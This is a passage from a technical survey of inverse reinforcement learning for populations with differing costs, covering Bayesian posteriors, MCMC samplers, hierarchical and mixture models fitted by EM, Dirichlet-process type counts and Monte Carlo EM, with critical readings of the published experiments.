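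The posterior narrows only where behaviour depends on the cost. If a driver never faces a trade-off, the relative weights stay poorly determined no matter how long the learner watches. A narrow posterior can also be wrong. If 10,000 people from the two-type population choose once each and the learner assumes they share a cost, the posterior for the cost difference settles near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The learner becomes almost certain that everyone is indifferent, even though nobody is.

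The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* mixes up two of these distributions when it calls maximum entropy a search for a distribution over reward functions. Its derivation yields a single weight vector and a distribution over trajectories.

Ju's method is harder to classify. Ju writes the result like a posterior, as a distribution of weights conditional on the demonstrations, but fits its parameters as one would to estimate a population, by maximising an integral over the weights. The integral covers random subsets of the demonstrations, not individual demonstrators. The distribution's spread therefore depends partly on how the method chooses the subsets, and does not directly measure differences between people or a learner's uncertainty.

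Confusing the posterior with the population can also make a method look worse than it is. In a grid-world test with one randomly varying reward, *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticizes a Bayesian baseline for missing the reward's variance. But a posterior for a fixed reward need not match that variance, and it should narrow with enough data. *MTRec* (2025), which infers user satisfaction in recommender systems, correctly notes that Bayesian methods place a probability distribution over deterministic reward functions.

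### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) proposed keeping all the rewards that could explain the demonstrations and giving each a probability, instead of picking one by a rule of thumb. This posterior over rewards later became a standard tool.

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior for a reward R is

p(R | data) ∝ p(data | R) × p(R),

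where p(R) is the prior, which expresses what the learner believed beforehand. Ramachandran and Amir let the probability of each recorded action rise exponentially with βQ*(s, a). Q* is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally from then on. The assumed expert can slip at every step but evaluates actions as if no more slips will follow. MLIRL and maximum causal entropy both build later randomness into the value of an action, so the three methods can assign different probabilities to the same choice even when β and the reward are identical.

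The prior matters most where the demonstrations give little information about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner with no relevant knowledge, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have rewards near zero. They suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the range for planning problems, where a few goal states are worth much more than the rest. They also tested a prior for dungeon games that links the rewards of similar situations. For example, once the player holds the treasure, it makes no difference whether a door is locked. This prior gave more accurate reward estimates than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

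Older methods that return a single cost usually assume a prior too, without stating it. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to most earlier algorithms, which they describe as searches for the peak of some posterior. Because these posteriors often have several peaks, Ramachandran and Amir advise against reporting only the highest one and prefer the mean.

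For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so the policy's average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner who wants to minimize the average loss of value should act optimally for the posterior mean reward. This is sensible when one expert has one unknown reward. If the rewards belong to different people, the same calculation finds the best compromise policy, but it doesn't predict what any of them will do. In the two-option example, the average cost difference is zero, though no one in that population has that difference.

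### Sampling the posterior

The posterior can rarely be computed directly, so most methods use Markov chain Monte Carlo. This takes a random walk through the possible rewards and spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step uses only the ratio of two rewards' probabilities, so the method never has to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum to one.

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward vectors. At each step it does the following:

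1. It picks a neighbouring reward vector at random.
2. It evaluates the current policy under the proposed reward.
3. If some action now beats the one that the policy prescribes, it updates the policy. A few rounds of planning usually suffice, because a small change in reward changes the best policy little.
4. It moves to the proposed reward if that is more probable. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two posterior probabilities, and stays where it is if the move fails.

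In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the posterior mean was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's estimate and led to better policies. The demonstrators were deliberately imperfect, as some had not finished learning the task and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For a 16-state problem, Ramachandran and Amir also generated many rewards and kept those that led the expert to the same trajectory. Their posterior samples had a spread similar to that of the kept rewards, which is a more direct check that the posterior correctly represents uncertainty about the reward.

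They also proved that the walk converges quickly, in a number of steps that grows roughly as N², where N is the number of states. The proof requires rewards of order 1/N. They argue that this hardly restricts the method, since one can rescale the mean reward afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But unless β grows to compensate, rewards that small make the assumed expert nearly indifferent between actions. The posterior then stays close to the prior, so the guarantee is strongest when the learner gains least from the demonstrations.

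Planning remains the main expense, because the likelihood requires Q* for every reward that the sampler considers. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes values Q and works out the reward that would produce them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the average value of the next state and action.

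Computing R from Q takes one pass through the Bellman equation, whereas computing Q from R requires solving the whole planning problem. A correction factor accounts for the change of variables, so the samples still follow the posterior for rewards. The calculation is also differentiable, which allows the use of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses the slope of the posterior to propose long moves that it will probably accept. Bajgar and colleagues report that ValueWalk scales better than PolicyWalk and works with continuous states.

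Variational inference is an alternative that takes less computation. It picks a simple family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior, but it may get the spread wrong even when the centre is right. The method in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needs the spread to decide which demonstration to request next. The paper reports that a variational method's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for this, so its experiments run a Monte Carlo sampler from scratch after every new demonstration.

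*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the posterior to decide when a robot has enough demonstrations. The robot receives one state-action pair at a time and computes a high-confidence bound on how much value its policy could be losing. This rule makes sense for one teacher because the posterior narrows. If each demonstration came from a different teacher, the same calculation could indicate that the robot has enough demonstrations when the posterior has only narrowed around an average across teachers.

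### Holding both distributions in one model

Ramachandran and Amir describe the expert's reward as a draw from a known prior. If "known" is dropped, the prior becomes the population distribution G, which other people's demonstrations can help to estimate. This is the idea of a hierarchical Bayesian model. It adds a hyperprior η, a probability distribution over the possible forms of G, and infers everything together:

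p(G, θ₁, …, θ_M | data) ∝ η(G) × G(θ₁) p(ξ₁ | θ₁) × … × G(θ_M) p(ξ_M | θ_M).

A learner can use this joint posterior to form beliefs about the population, each demonstrator, and someone who has not yet appeared. Observing more people makes the learner more certain of G, while observing more demonstrations from one person makes it more certain of that person's θ. These uncertainties can shrink at different rates, and both are distinct from the spread of G itself.

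In the two-option example, suppose a learner knows the two cost differences but not how many people hold each, and starts with a uniform prior over the first group's share. After the learner observes 100 people whose groups are clear, split evenly between the two, it estimates the share at 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a new person then picks option 1 once, the learner assigns an 88 percent probability to that person belonging to the first group and a 79 percent probability to their next choice also being option 1. A learner that knew nothing about other people, and considered every choice probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, would predict option 1 with 67 percent probability. After the person picks option 1 four times in a row, the first learner's prediction is 88 percent and the second's is 83 percent, a smaller gap than before, because knowledge of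 the population helps most when the learner has seen few of a person's choices.

The learner's inference can also be wrong. An indifferent person has a one in sixteen chance of picking option 1 four times in a row. If that happens, the learner assigns that person to the first group with more than 99.9 percent probability, because the model doesn't include indifferent people.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf gave inverse reinforcement learning this hierarchical structure in 2011. Their model keeps the uncertainty about G, which matters when there are only a few demonstrators. They contrast this with empirical Bayes, which picks a single best population distribution, for example by maximising the marginal likelihood, and then treats it as known. Their model gives each demonstrator a separate rationality parameter β and requires the rewards of all states to sum to one. This constraint fixes the scale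 of the reward, so a large β and a large reward no longer explain the same behaviour.

Their simplest algorithm draws many candidate populations from the hyperprior. For each candidate, it draws a reward and a β for every demonstration, then weights the whole set by how probable the set makes the data. Nearly all sets fit badly, so a few get most of the weight, and longer demonstrations make this worse. A Metropolis-Hastings sampler, which takes a random walk like PolicyWalk's, did slightly better in their first test.

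Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf called the softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify". Their second model drops it and puts a prior on how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. It infers plausible policies from the recorded actions, computes how much value each policy would lose under each candidate reward, and gives more weight to rewards that make this loss small. With long demonstrations, this was much more efficient than drawing rewards from the prior, though each sample took longer to compute.

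They compared the hierarchical softmax model with a flat version that assumes everyone shares one reward. The test used random decision problems, with a separate reward and one 50-step demonstration for each task. With 20 tasks, the flat model's policies were already better than the demonstrator's, and the hierarchical model's were better still. As the number of tasks grew, the hierarchical model's advantage increased, while the flat model slowly got worse because each new demonstration added another reward to average in. The simulated rewards came from the kind of hierarchy that the model assumes, so the test shows what the method gains when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for people.

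Psychologists use the same structure to model simpler decisions. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) fits it to choices in a repeated gambling task, estimating both how a choice parameter varies across participants and that parameter's posterior for each participant.

A hierarchical model can also leave the number of distinct costs open. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) draws G from a Dirichlet process, so the population consists of discrete values of θ that several demonstrators can share. The paper tests the model on 20 short trajectories through a grid of coloured objects, half from a simulated expert who liked red and avoided blue and half from one with the opposite tastes. After 500 rounds of sampling, the model found two groups and sorted every trajectory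 correctly. A run stopped after 300 rounds found three groups, so a spread of costs can also come from stopping the sampler too early.

The method sorted the trajectories more accurately than it recovered the reward weights. Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled the true and recovered weights to length 1 and found an average distance of 1.355 between them. That corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, where 90 would mean the two were unrelated. The single averaged reward was slightly closer to the nearest true reward, at a distance of 1.194. Sorting only required each recovered reward to predict its own group's moves better than the other reward did, and many wrong weights can do that. The grid also contained no blue objects, so the demonstrations could not show whether either expert cared about them.

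## Mixtures: sorting demonstrations into types with one cost each

If people fall into a few groups and everyone in a group shares a cost, the population distribution G reduces to a short list of costs. A mixture model has K types. Each type k has its own weights θₖ and its own share ρₖ of the demonstrations, and the shares add up to one. The probability of a demonstration is then

p(ξ) = ρ₁ p(ξ | θ₁) + … + ρ_K p(ξ | θ_K).

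Each trajectory has one type throughout, unlike in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), where the type can switch between steps.

If each demonstration were labeled with its type, one could divide the data by label and run single-cost inference K times. If one knew the K costs, one could infer the labels with Bayes' theorem. The observer usually knows neither the labels nor the costs, so expectation-maximization (EM) starts with a guess and alternates between these two easier problems.

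### Deriving the two steps

The log-likelihood of N demonstrations is the sum over i of log Σₖ ρₖ p(ξᵢ | θₖ). The sum inside the logarithm ties the types together, so the best weights for one type depend on the weights of all the others. EM gets around this with a lower bound. Take any probabilities zᵢₖ that sum to one over the types. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

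log Σₖ ρₖ p(ξᵢ | θₖ) ≥ Σₖ zᵢₖ log [ρₖ p(ξᵢ | θₖ) / zᵢₖ].

The two sides are equal when the ratio in brackets is the same for every type, which requires

zᵢₖ = ρₖ p(ξᵢ | θₖ) / Σⱼ ρⱼ p(ξᵢ | θⱼ).

This is the probability that demonstration i belongs to type k under the current guess. The E-step computes it for every demonstration and type.

The M-step holds these probabilities fixed and raises the right-hand side. The shares and the weights appear in separate terms, which gives two separate updates:

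ρₖ = Σᵢ zᵢₖ / N,

θₖ = arg max over θ of Σᵢ zᵢₖ log p(ξᵢ | θ).

The second update fits a single cost as usual, but weights demonstration i by zᵢₖ. Under maximum entropy, the gradient is still the expected features minus the observed ones, weighted the same way. The E-step makes the lower bound equal to the likelihood at the current parameters, and the M-step raises the bound, so the likelihood never decreases. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues derived this algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning and used MLIRL for the M-step.

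In the two-option example from the previous section, two equally common types pick option 1 with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. If someone picks option 1 three times out of four, their sequence of choices has probability 0.88³ × 0.12 = 0.082 under the first type and 0.12³ × 0.88 = 0.0015 under the second. The E-step therefore assigns this person to the first type with probability 0.082 / (0.082 + 0.0015) = 0.98. It assigns someone who picks both options equally often to each type with probability 0.5, so their choices count half towards each type's fit.

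The next table shows the iterations of EM on a large sample from this population, with four choices per person. The initial guess is that the two types pick option 1 with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40. These two probabilities sum to 1 at every iteration.

| Round | First type picks option 1 | Cost difference | z after four picks of option 1 | z after three picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
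| 1 | 73% | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 85% | 1.76 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 88% | 1.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The first guess is poor but in the right direction, and each sorting improves the next fit. If both types had started at 50 percent, every z would have been 0.5, the M-step would have returned the same cost for both types, and EM would have stayed at the single-cost solution.

Each M-step involves K inverse reinforcement learning problems, each of which requires repeated planning. But by the argument above, the M-step only has to raise the bound, not maximize it. In *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017), Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu therefore save computation by only partly solving each problem before they sort the demonstrations again.

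### Puddles and four ways to drive

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried EM on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One simulated expert always avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. They used 12 unlabelled trajectories, five from the first expert and seven from the second. They set K to 5, ran EM for ten rounds, and matched the resulting clusters to the experts by hand.

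EM returned two distinct policies and three copies. The copies don't harm prediction, because two identical types with shares of 20 and 30 percent give every trajectory the same probability as one type with a share of 50 percent. The likelihood therefore doesn't penalise duplication, and the number of clusters in the output can be larger than the number of different costs.

EM assigned the clear trajectories to the right expert. Others were ambiguous, since someone who ignores puddles may still miss them by chance. EM gave one trajectory from the second expert a 0.3 probability of belonging to the first, which is more informative than a firm label.

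The second test used a simulated highway with three lanes, an off-road strip on either side and other cars to steer around. One person drove in four styles:

- "Safe" avoided collisions and stayed on the road.
- "Student" avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road.
- "Demolition" hit every car and stayed on the road.
- "Nasty" hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road.

The recordings ranged from ten seconds to two minutes of driving, and K was 6. The learner was then given a new Student trajectory, computed how likely each type was to have produced it, and acted on a merged reward. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared this with a learner that used only the new trajectory and with one that treated all the recordings as coming from a single expert. EM earned more of Student's reward than either, whether the M-step used MLIRL or maximum entropy.

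The instructions made the styles as distinct as possible, with half seeking collisions and half avoiding them, so the test favours a mixture. The evaluation also covered only Student. The experiment is good evidence that EM can separate opposed costs and that doing so helps with a newcomer. It couldn't show whether ordinary drivers fall into separate types, because the types came from the instructions.

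### Similar likelihoods, different costs

EM climbs to a nearby peak of the likelihood, and a mixture's likelihood usually has many peaks. For example, a bad start might put half of each true type into each cluster, and the M-step would then fit two costs, each a compromise between the types. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) found that some of these poor solutions have a good likelihood, which makes them hard to spot.

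They address this by sorting the demonstrations before learning any costs. They compute each trajectory's features and run k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around K centres. The fraction of trajectories in each cluster gives the initial shares. For the initial costs, they either run a single-cost fit on each cluster or use the cluster's average features directly as reward weights. They then run EM from these initial values.

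The two-expert puddle grid was too simple to test this, so Snoswell and colleagues built ElementWorld, a grid that wraps around from left to right. An agent must travel from the bottom row to the top through winding lanes of different materials, such as water, dirt and grass. Each agent has a favourite material, which costs 1 per step, while the others cost 10. The main test used three materials and 100 unlabelled demonstrations, and a tenth of the moves went in a random direction. They repeated it in 100 randomly generated worlds, with maximum entropy as the likelihood and K set correctly to 3.

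| Starting point | EM rounds | Seconds | Negative log-likelihood | Sorting error | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 137 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| k-means, then a fit per cluster | 3.4 | 33 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| k-means, then average features | 5.1 | 22 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| True labels, no EM | – | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The sorting error is 0 for a perfect grouping and about 1 for a random one. The last column shows how much value an agent would lose by optimising the learned cost instead of the true one. This loss is computed under the most favourable pairing of learned costs with true ones, splitting a type where the shares differ. The warm start with a fit per cluster cut the loss by 45 percent and did about as well as using the true labels.

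Snoswell and colleagues conclude that peaks with nearly equal likelihood can differ greatly in the costs they contain. The confidence intervals for the likelihood, roughly ±0.7, do overlap, but they include differences between the 100 worlds, some of which are harder than others. Comparing the fits within each world might show that some of the bad ones do have lower likelihood. In that case, running EM from several random starts and keeping the fit with the highest likelihood would also help, though it would take much more computation.

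They also prove a guarantee for the average-features version. It bounds how far the first round of EM will move the membership probabilities. If k-means misplaces a fraction δ of the trajectories, the average total change per demonstration is at most

2δ + (1 − δ) × 2(K − 1) / (B + K − 1),

where B grows exponentially with the separation between clusters. With K = 3, δ = 0.05 and B = 100, this is 0.14, out of a possible 2. The paper calls such a start near-optimal, but the bound measures closeness to a point where EM stops moving, not closeness to the true costs. It is reassuring only because the theorem also assumes that the clusters are distinct and that k-means has found most of them.

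On real data, the benefit of a warm start was mainly speed. Snoswell and colleagues fitted three types to taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments with 24 features for road type, lanes and region. Each of eight runs used 1,000 trips for training and 8,000 for testing. The warm start with a separate fit for each cluster took 68 minutes on average, against 198 for a random start, and the likelihoods were practically equal. The warm start based on average features took longer than the random start, which they attribute to overlapping clusters.

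Most of the learned costs were similar across starts. Between 85 and 90 percent of drivers appeared to prefer roads with higher speed limits, while the remaining types favoured other kinds of road or the eastern suburbs. The type that seems to prefer the eastern suburbs could consist of drivers whose passengers wanted to go there, because Z in the paper's likelihood covers all trajectories, including those to other destinations.

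### Trajectories that share most of their steps

Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022), in *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, consider a driver who may be heading for any of three destinations, where all three routes use the same road until the first exit. They use the term "shared pair" for a state and action that occur under more than one intention.

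Shared pairs should not affect the sorting, because the E-step compares products of action probabilities, and if two types treat the shared road identically, those factors cancel. In a drive of 100 steps with 95 on the shared road, the last five determine the type. But the cancellation depends on accurate costs. If one type's fitted cost makes each shared step 5 percent more probable than the other's does, the difference compounds to a factor of about 100 over 95 steps, which can outweigh clear evidence from the exit.

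InfoGAIL and IntentionGAIL, two imitation methods from 2017, learn a policy for each intention without explicit clustering. They encourage behaviour that makes the intentions easy to tell apart. Bighashdel and colleagues show that this penalises state-action pairs shared between intentions. For example, driving along a road shared by routes to different destinations doesn't reveal which one the driver is heading for, so it gets a lower reward even when it matches the demonstrations perfectly.

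They return to EM, which is difficult without a model of the environment because the E-step needs Z for every type. If the estimate of Z for one type is ten times too large, the odds of that type are ten times too small, and the 0.98 in the two-option example falls to about 0.85.

Bighashdel and colleagues solve this with a mixture of logistic regressions. Logistic regression learns to distinguish demonstrated behaviour from other behaviour, and log Z is fitted as one more constant. A second neural network estimates the probability of each intention directly, so the method doesn't have to apply Bayes' theorem to every demonstration. In four simulated robotics tasks and a synthetic driving task with adjustable overlap, the method imitated the demonstrations better than the two 2017 methods, and its advantage grew as the intentions became harder to separate.

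### Sorting people without a simulator

Sometimes the learner has only the recordings and can't try out a policy, either because no simulator exists or because experimenting on a real road would be dangerous. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of EM for this situation.

Their method uses the fact that at an optimum, small changes to the policy bring no improvement. Suppose that braking slightly more gently would lower a driver's acceleration score by 6 per unit of change and raise the gap score by 3. If the driver's present braking is optimal, the two effects must cancel, so 6θ(acceleration) = 3θ(gap) and the gap weight is twice the acceleration weight. The recordings are enough to estimate both slopes, so the driver doesn't have to drive again with different braking.

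The method first fits a policy to each person's recorded actions. It then estimates how small changes in that policy's parameters would affect the expected total of each feature. For a candidate θ, these effects combine into the slope of the person's total cost, which should be zero if θ is right. The likelihood of θ depends on how far the estimated slope is from zero relative to its sampling error, so a noisy estimate from a few trajectories counts for less than a precise one. This likelihood replaces p(ξ | θ) in EM, so there is no Z to compute.

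The drawback is that Ramponi and colleagues need to know who produced each trajectory, which is a stronger assumption about the data. They therefore sort people rather than individual trajectories. They also fix K in advance and assume that each person's policy is optimal for that person's cost. Under that last assumption, someone who brakes too hard out of habit would appear to care less about comfort.

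They tested it in a puddle world with continuous movement and two types. In the type that avoids puddles, one agent always went up first, another always went down first, and a third chose at random between these equally good routes. The method grouped these agents together more accurately than MLIRL did, and took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds compared with 61 to 93 for MLIRL. MLIRL had to discretise the actions, which may explain some of its errors. Sorting also helped with cost estimation, because the method could recover the right weights from the two opposite routes pooled together but not from the agent who always went up alone.

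Ramponi and colleagues then applied it to 14 Twitter accounts, treating each decision whether to retweet a post as an action. Their data included 468,304 tweets from the accounts these users followed. With K = 3, the weights were as follows.

| Group | Accounts | Popularity of the retweeted post | Number of recent retweets | Time since last retweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
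| 2 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Group 3, which had the highest weight on popularity, consisted of a bot, a company and two human-resources managers. The algorithm had no data on which accounts were commercial, so this is weak evidence that the groups reflect real differences between users. It is weak because there were only 14 accounts and the researchers interpreted the groups after the sorting. The researchers also didn't know which tweets a user had seen and not retweeted. They assumed that each user had a 1 percent chance of seeing any given tweet, so many of the choices not to retweet were simulated.

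### Choosing the number of types

We can't choose K by maximizing the likelihood, because adding a type never lowers the maximum. Snoswell and colleagues mention two standard methods. Cross-validation selects the K that best predicts demonstrations left out of the fit. The Bayesian information criterion subtracts ½ log N per parameter from the log-likelihood and selects the K with the highest result. Both require a separate EM run for every candidate K. For the Porto taxis, Snoswell and colleagues used less computation by estimating K from the trajectory features before learning any costs.

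Choi and Kim's 2012 model infers K together with the costs. Its Dirichlet-process prior allows unlimited types, of which any finite dataset uses only some. One can describe the prior as a seating rule for a restaurant, which is why statisticians call it the Chinese restaurant process. Demonstrations enter one at a time and choose a table. If M − 1 demonstrations already have a type and Mₖ of them belong to type k, the next one joins

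- type k with probability Mₖ / (M − 1 + α),
- a new type with probability α / (M − 1 + α).

Under the prior, a demonstration is more likely to join a type that already has many members, and the concentration parameter α controls how likely it is to start a new type. The probability of each assignment is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the demonstration under that type.

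The restaurant rule can correct a mistake caused by fixing the number of types. Suppose 20 people are already sorted into the two types of the earlier example, ten in each, and α = 1. A new person picks each option twice. With K fixed at 2, this person has to belong to one of the two types. Under the restaurant rule, if every choice probability is equally likely for a new type, the chance that this person belongs to a new type is 13 percent. After twelve choices split six and six, it is 75 percent. The model can discover indifferent people whom a two-type model would force into the wrong group, but it takes more than four choices to do so.

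The prior still affects K, the number of types. With α = 1, the expected number is about 3 for 12 demonstrations and about 7.5 for 1,000, and it keeps growing with the data even if the population has exactly two types. In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020), Arora and colleagues counter this growth by combining elements of the Dirichlet process with maximum entropy in a single optimisation problem that also favours the fewest types that can explain the data. Their method keeps behaviour within each type as random as the features allow while making the sorting of demonstrations into types as orderly as possible. They report that it improved on earlier methods in a domain inspired by a real task, and that the learned behaviours matched the observed ones "for the most part".

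Choi and Kim's rewards are weighted sums of given features. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use neural networks instead. A shared network with five hidden layers computes new features from the description of a state, and each type has its own linear weights on those features. Because all types share the network, every demonstration helps to train it.

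With unlimited types, the exact E-step becomes intractable. One of the two algorithms computes a demonstration's probabilities of belonging to each existing type and to one randomly initialised new type, then draws one type from them. The other proposes a type from the restaurant rule and accepts or rejects it according to how well it explains the trajectory. Both delete types with no demonstrations left. The first algorithm takes longer per round but needs fewer rounds, and was faster overall.

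Bighashdel and colleagues compared these algorithms with Choi and Kim's method and with EM using MLIRL at K = 2, 3 and 4. The tests used an 8 × 8 grid with linear rewards and two 32 × 32 grids where the reward depends on combinations of nearby coloured objects. Each world had three true types. The new algorithms lost less value than the others, especially in the two larger grids. The other methods could represent only linear rewards, so much of that gap may come from the neural network rather than from K.

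A second experiment isolates the effect of K by giving the same network a fixed K of 2 or 5 and varying the true number of types from one to six, with 16 demonstrations per type. Performance suffered when K was too low or too high, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number. With too few types, demonstrations with different aims have to share one cost, and with too many, each cost may be learned from fewer demonstrations.

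In the adaptive versions, the user doesn't choose K but still influences it through a setting, α. With three true types, performance was best for α between about 0.5 and 1. Smaller values gave too few types and larger values too many. Tuning α against the true rewards is possible only in a simulation.

### Shared rules and different tastes

A driver who never enters a bus lane may dislike it or may not be allowed there. If drivers with different tastes all stay out, a prohibition becomes the better explanation. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* builds this idea into a mixture. Its method, MOCI, gives each type its own weights, but all types share one set C of forbidden states. A trajectory that enters C has probability zero, and Z sums only over trajectories that stay out.

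After each round of EM, MOCI considers the states that no demonstration visited. Forbidding such a state removes some trajectories from Z and none from the data, so it can only raise the likelihood. MOCI forbids the state that raises it most and repeats until the gain falls below a threshold. Without the threshold, it would eventually forbid every unvisited state whose removal raises the likelihood.

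The main test used a 6 × 6 grid with grass, rocks and impassable water. Ten trajectories came from a simulated expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. MOCI learned both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, along with some ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited. On a 5 × 5 grid, its average squared error in identifying forbidden states was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single kind of expert.

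The paper's ablation suggests that the mixture accounts for little of this improvement, because MOCI kept almost all of its lead over the earlier methods with only one type. Over 50 repetitions, reducing K from 2 to 1 raised the error only from 0.023 to 0.027 and lowered the share of true constraints that MOCI found from 95.5 to 93.5 percent.

The gain in fit was small too. The average log-likelihood per trajectory was −203.70 with two types and −203.73 with one. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, and over 50 repetitions it may well be. But a single dataset of 20 trajectories, as in the main test, would be only about twice as likely under two types as under one. The second type adds about five parameters, and to justify them under the Bayesian information criterion, the total log-likelihood would have to rise by 7.5, but it rises by only 0.7. Someone with only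 one such dataset would therefore have little reason to infer the two kinds of expert it actually contained.

### Student and patient records

Islam applies EM to human decisions with EM-EDM, a method from a 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues. The M-step uses energy-based distribution matching, or EDM, which trains a neural network to match both the recorded actions and the states in which they occur. EDM needs only recordings and can handle many continuous features. The network scores each action, and a softmax of the scores gives the policy. EM-EDM therefore returns a policy for each type rather than cost weights that one could read and compare. Islam attributes the differences between these policies to different reward functions, but different skills or habits could also produce them.

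The students used a tutoring system for probability. Before each problem, they chose whether to solve it alone, study a worked solution or solve it with the tutor. Of 128 students over two semesters, Islam kept the 53 who moved to a higher performance group between the pre-test and post-test or stayed in the top group. The system described each moment of their work by 142 features, such as time per step and the number of hints.

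In five-fold cross-validation, EM-EDM predicted 79.5 percent of the choices correctly, against 73.7 percent for EDM with one policy for everyone. In a stricter test, which used 24 students from one semester for training and 29 from the next for testing, EM-EDM still led by 74.5 percent to 66.9. But a mixture must assign a student to a type before it can predict that student's choices. If the assignment uses the student's whole record, that record includes the choices to be predicted, and the comparison overstates the mixture's advantage.

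The types look less stable than the predictions. Islam chose K by adding types until one came out empty or the likelihood barely changed. This gave four types for all 53 students, with 25, 13, 11 and 4 members, but five for the 24 first-semester students alone. Two of those five had only two members each. The four types did not differ significantly in test scores, learning gains or training time, though selecting successful students had left little room for such differences.

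EM-EDM had mixed results on three sets of hospital records on the prevention of septic shock. On the largest, MIMIC-III, it clearly outperformed EDM with a single policy, with an area under the curve of 0.78 compared with 0.64 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1). On the CCHS records, EM-EDM had the higher area under the curve (0.61 to 0.55), but the single policy had the higher F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms (0.63 to 0.61). On the Mayo Clinic records, EM-EDM had the higher F1 score (0.80 to 0.70) but the lower area under the curve (0.60 to 0.64).

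Islam suggests that the two smaller datasets, each at most about a tenth the size of MIMIC-III, contain less variety for separate policies to capture. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the clinicians vary just as much but there is too little data per type to learn their policies well. Fitting the mixture to random subsets of MIMIC-III the size of the other two datasets would help distinguish these explanations.

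## Fitting a continuous distribution of costs in one procedure

People's preferences for comfort or speed may vary smoothly, in which case a density over the weights θ describes the population better than a mixture of a few costs. The density is harder to fit because the integral ∫ p(ξ | θ) dG(θ) covers every possible θ instead of K types, and each θ has its own normalizer Z.

One solution is to approximate the integral with random samples of θ and fit a flexible density to them, as Ju does. Another is to train a neural network to map a demonstration to a short code, which a second network turns into a reward.

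### Monte Carlo EM

Expectation-maximization can also fit a continuous density, with each demonstrator's θ as the hidden variable instead of a type label. Given the current population distribution Gₜ, the E-step requires the posterior over demonstrator i's θ, which is proportional to Gₜ(θ) p(ξᵢ | θ). This posterior rarely has a closed form, so Monte Carlo EM (Wei and Tanner, 1990) draws samples from it. The M-step then fits the next G to the pooled samples from all demonstrators.

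An invented example shows why the samples must take both Gₜ and the demonstration into account. Suppose drivers' true weights on comfort have a variance of 1, and estimating a driver's weight from one demonstration adds an error that also has a variance of 1. Estimating each driver separately gives weights with a variance of 2, half of which is error. If Monte Carlo EM starts from a population variance of 2 and is given the error variance, successive rounds give 1.56, 1.35 and so on, down to the correct value of 1. The E-step pulls uncertain estimates towards the population mean, which removes the variance added by the error.

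Bighashdel and colleagues' sampler for assigning demonstrations to types is also a form of Monte Carlo EM. The restaurant rule proposes a type, and the sampler accepts it with probability min(1, p(ξ | new type) / p(ξ | current type)), so in the long run the sampled types follow the posterior. In their tests, the sampler did slightly worse than their other algorithm.

### Ju's procedure

Ju presents stochastic inverse reinforcement learning as a form of Monte Carlo EM. The population distribution G_φ is a mixture of Gaussians over the weights, with parameters φ. The objective is to choose φ to maximise

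the average over subsets O of ∫ p(O | θ) dG_φ(θ),

where O ranges over all subsets that contain at least a fraction ε of the demonstrations. In the main experiments ε is 0.95 and the mixture has three components. The algorithm starts from a random mixture and repeats these steps:

1. Draw N weight vectors from the current mixture. N is 10 in the first round.
2. For each vector, draw one of the permitted subsets at random.
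3. Move each vector uphill on the maximum-entropy likelihood of its own subset, in 20 gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.01.
4. Refit the Gaussian mixture to the moved vectors, using ordinary EM.
5. Double N.

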